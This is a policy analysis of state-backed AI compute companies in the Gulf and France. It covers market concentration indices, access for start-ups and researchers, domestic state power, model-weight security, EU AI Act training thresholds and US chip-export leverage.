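Published plans are a poor guide to how much capacity the world will have in 2030, because many developers haven't announced their sites for that year yet. The plans total 48.5 GW, and Humain's share looks larger when measured against them, since its 3 GW target for 2030 is 6% of that total. But the three companies' current spending could close the gap between 20 GW and 48.5 GW in about a year and a half.

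### The concentration index, calculated twice

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten suppliers of equal size score 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated.

Google holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together hold 46%, or 11.5% each if their shares are equal. The calculation leaves out the remaining 29% because it belongs to many smaller owners and would add little to the index.

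25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

If the world total were 100 GW and all three companies reached their most ambitious targets, a scenario chosen to make their effect visible, Humain would have 6 GW, G42 would have its full 5 GW campus and Mistral would have 1 GW. Together they would hold 12%, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion.

The result depends on whether the capacity that the champions lease out is counted by owner or by user. For example, Humain would own all 84 MW in its October 2026 plan, but 50 MW of that (60%) is for an American customer. The plan therefore adds 84 MW to the independent supply if capacity is counted by owner, but 34 MW if it is counted by user. The last column below applies the same 60% share to all three champions and divides the leased capacity equally among Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

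| | Without the champions | Champions as independent owners | Leased capacity assigned to its users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 22% | 22% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, each | 11.5% | 10.12% | 11.92% |
| Humain | 0% | 6% | 2.4% |
| G42 | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Mistral | 0% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Index by company | 1,154 | 956 | 1,062 |
| Index with the five US companies as one | 5,041 | 3,966 | 4,865 |

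Leasing removes more than half of the improvement if each company counts separately, and over four-fifths if the five American companies count as a single supplier. Counting them as one makes sense if the worry is that Washington could give them all the same order. *Artificial Intelligence* finds a similar contrast among developers of AI models, with a concentration index near 500 by company and above 5,000 by country.

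The 60% figure is too low for G42 if the reported chip quota, which reserves four-fifths of the chips for American companies, holds. It could be too high for Mistral. The calculation is also incomplete, because the hyperscalers rent out much of their capacity and no public data shows how much each customer uses. Assigning that capacity to its users as well would lower all three results.

### Who gets to use the machines

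Government bodies have gained the most so far. Core42 serves dozens of them in Abu Dhabi, and the Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses Humain's cloud to run inspections. The July 2026 US rule in the Federal Register strengthens this pattern in the UAE because it exempts ministries and the armed forces, but not ordinary start-ups, from chip licences.

Start-ups with funding can rent GPUs at published prices. At Scaleway's rate of €7.50 per GPU-hour, renting an eight-GPU machine for three months costs about €131,000.

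8 GPUs × 2,190 hours × €7.50 ≈ €131,000

A company that has raised a few million euros can afford that, but most university research groups can't. The state-backed companies' largest offers suit neither group, because Mistral's compute units require a commitment of about five years and Humain's planned venture fund would back only start-ups that agree to run their computing or employ people in Saudi Arabia. None of the three companies appears to publish how much capacity it sets aside for universities or small firms.

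The programmes that do allocate compute to such users are government programmes and don't depend on a champion. France lets researchers use its Jean Zay supercomputer free of charge if they publish their results. An extension that opened in 2025 added 1,456 H100 GPUs, about a thirtieth of the compute in Mistral's first deployment. In 2025 India offered start-ups and researchers time on tens of thousands of GPUs for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Private companies own the GPUs, and the government pays part of the bill. A state that mainly wants wider access can therefore subsidise users without owning a cloud company.

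The United States has a similar scheme, the National AI Research Resource. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants Congress to increase the scheme's funding because rising chip prices could leave researchers without access to compute.

The benefit to poorer countries is less clear. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Every country pays world prices for the hardware, which makes up most of the cost, so production costs differ by only 12–20%. Buyers' doubts about data protection or political stability easily outweigh this difference. The model explains why cheap electricity alone doesn't enable a poor country to sell compute abroad. It also casts doubt on Saudi Arabia's belief, which Kahn reports, that it can serve AI for 30% less than the United States.

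A customer in Pakistan or Ethiopia is unlikely to save much with a Gulf supplier, but might value having another company to buy from. G42's planned data centres in Cairo and Kenya would put machines closer to such customers, though G42 would still decide who could rent them and at what price.

The champions can also add only a limited amount to the world's supply of compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that hosting more compute in Europe probably wouldn't increase the total, because chip factories are already working close to capacity. While that lasts, a GPU installed in Riyadh is one that another buyer didn't get. Access to compute becomes slightly less concentrated if that buyer is Amazon, but more concentrated if it is a small cloud company in Brazil.

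### More suppliers, or more powerful states?

The case for state-backed data centre companies rests on the power that a few companies now have over everyone else. ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, calls control over compute "the central factor concentrating power in AI". A customer with a second supplier is harder to overcharge or cut off. When the US government limited foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, a French company that ran Mistral's models on French machines could have kept working.

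The strongest objection to the argument for independent suppliers is that state-backed companies lease much of their new capacity to the companies whose power they are supposed to limit. Microsoft, for example, can set its own terms when it resells compute it rents from Mistral. The argument still holds for machines that a state-backed company rents out under its own name, but these are a small part of what G42 is building.

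State-backed AI companies can also strengthen governments at home. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead. The paper is mostly about power between states, but the domestic danger is just as real. In Abu Dhabi, the national security adviser chairs a company that hosts government systems and rents out GPUs. The Saudi state owns both a cloud company and the country's main Arabic model, ALLaM, which its developers designed to avoid politically sensitive subjects, according to Kahn. A Saudi start-up that wanted to offer a chatbot that discusses those subjects might have to rent its machines from the company that made ALLaM.

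Defenders can answer that a cloud company adds little to the power of governments that already control the police and much of the telecoms industry, and that residents can also use foreign services such as ChatGPT. But compute does add something, because cheap AI lets a government read and sort far more messages than its officers could. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* makes the more practical argument that, although the Gulf partners aren't democracies, the United States can build transparency and accountability into its agreements with them. The conditions made public so far are mainly about security and China, and they would do little to protect an Emirati citizen whose own government misused the compute.

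In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, so they conclude that companies should accept double the American power price to open a year earlier. The cost of delay explains why democracies lose some of these projects. The United States and the UAE come top of their ranking of countries. A European government that wants fewer of these projects in Abu Dhabi would probably achieve more by speeding up its grid connections, as France has done for Fouju, than by criticising G42.

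### Oversight and the protection of models

The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Every data centre that runs the model needs a copy, so a thief has to get into only one. More sites in more countries mean more staff with access and more governments that could pressure those staff. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* adds that adversaries may increasingly target such sites to harm their rivals, as Iran did in the Gulf.

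More sites also make it harder to supervise the training of powerful models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE holds 160,000 H100-equivalents, and each manages 40% of its maximum of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the site could reach that threshold in about 43 hours.

160,000 × 10¹⁵ × 40% = 6.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second

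10²⁵ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 156,000 seconds ≈ 1.8 days

A developer could cross the European threshold in the UAE in under two days. If it never offered the model in the EU, European regulators would have no authority over it, and Emirati officials would have to check it.

New Lines Institute (2026) is more optimistic and argues that a system of security tiers can protect American chips in the UAE. The tiers would help prevent the theft of chips, but someone can copy model weights without moving any hardware. A stronger reply is that security depends more on the operator than on the country. OpenAI could guard a data centre in Abu Dhabi better than a careless company guards one in Texas, and it could keep its newest models out of sites it didn't trust. Large clusters are also difficult to hide, as Epoch AI's satellite images of Stargate UAE show, though outsiders can't tell from such images what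 the owners are training.

### American leverage

All three champions depend on American chips, which gives Washington influence over them. CNAS argues that the current chip shortage has increased this influence, because a buyer that loses its American supply has few alternatives. The UAE has acted accordingly. G42 gave up Huawei equipment, and in November 2026 the UAE was among the countries deepening their AI cooperation with Washington, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026).

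Critics of export limits warn that the US could destroy its leverage by using it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that strict limits could push other countries towards a rival set of technologies led by China. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but China can't replace Nvidia soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Gulf companies can still adopt Chinese software, because they can run Chinese open models on American chips, and Aramco has spoken publicly about using these models.

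Supporters of tighter limits have a different objection. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that a country with more chips than it can use may rent them to Chinese developers, and that ByteDance and Alibaba already use large numbers of American chips in Malaysia. Humain would be tempted to do the same if it built data centres faster than it found customers, though the US government can still forbid such rentals in Humain's chip licences.
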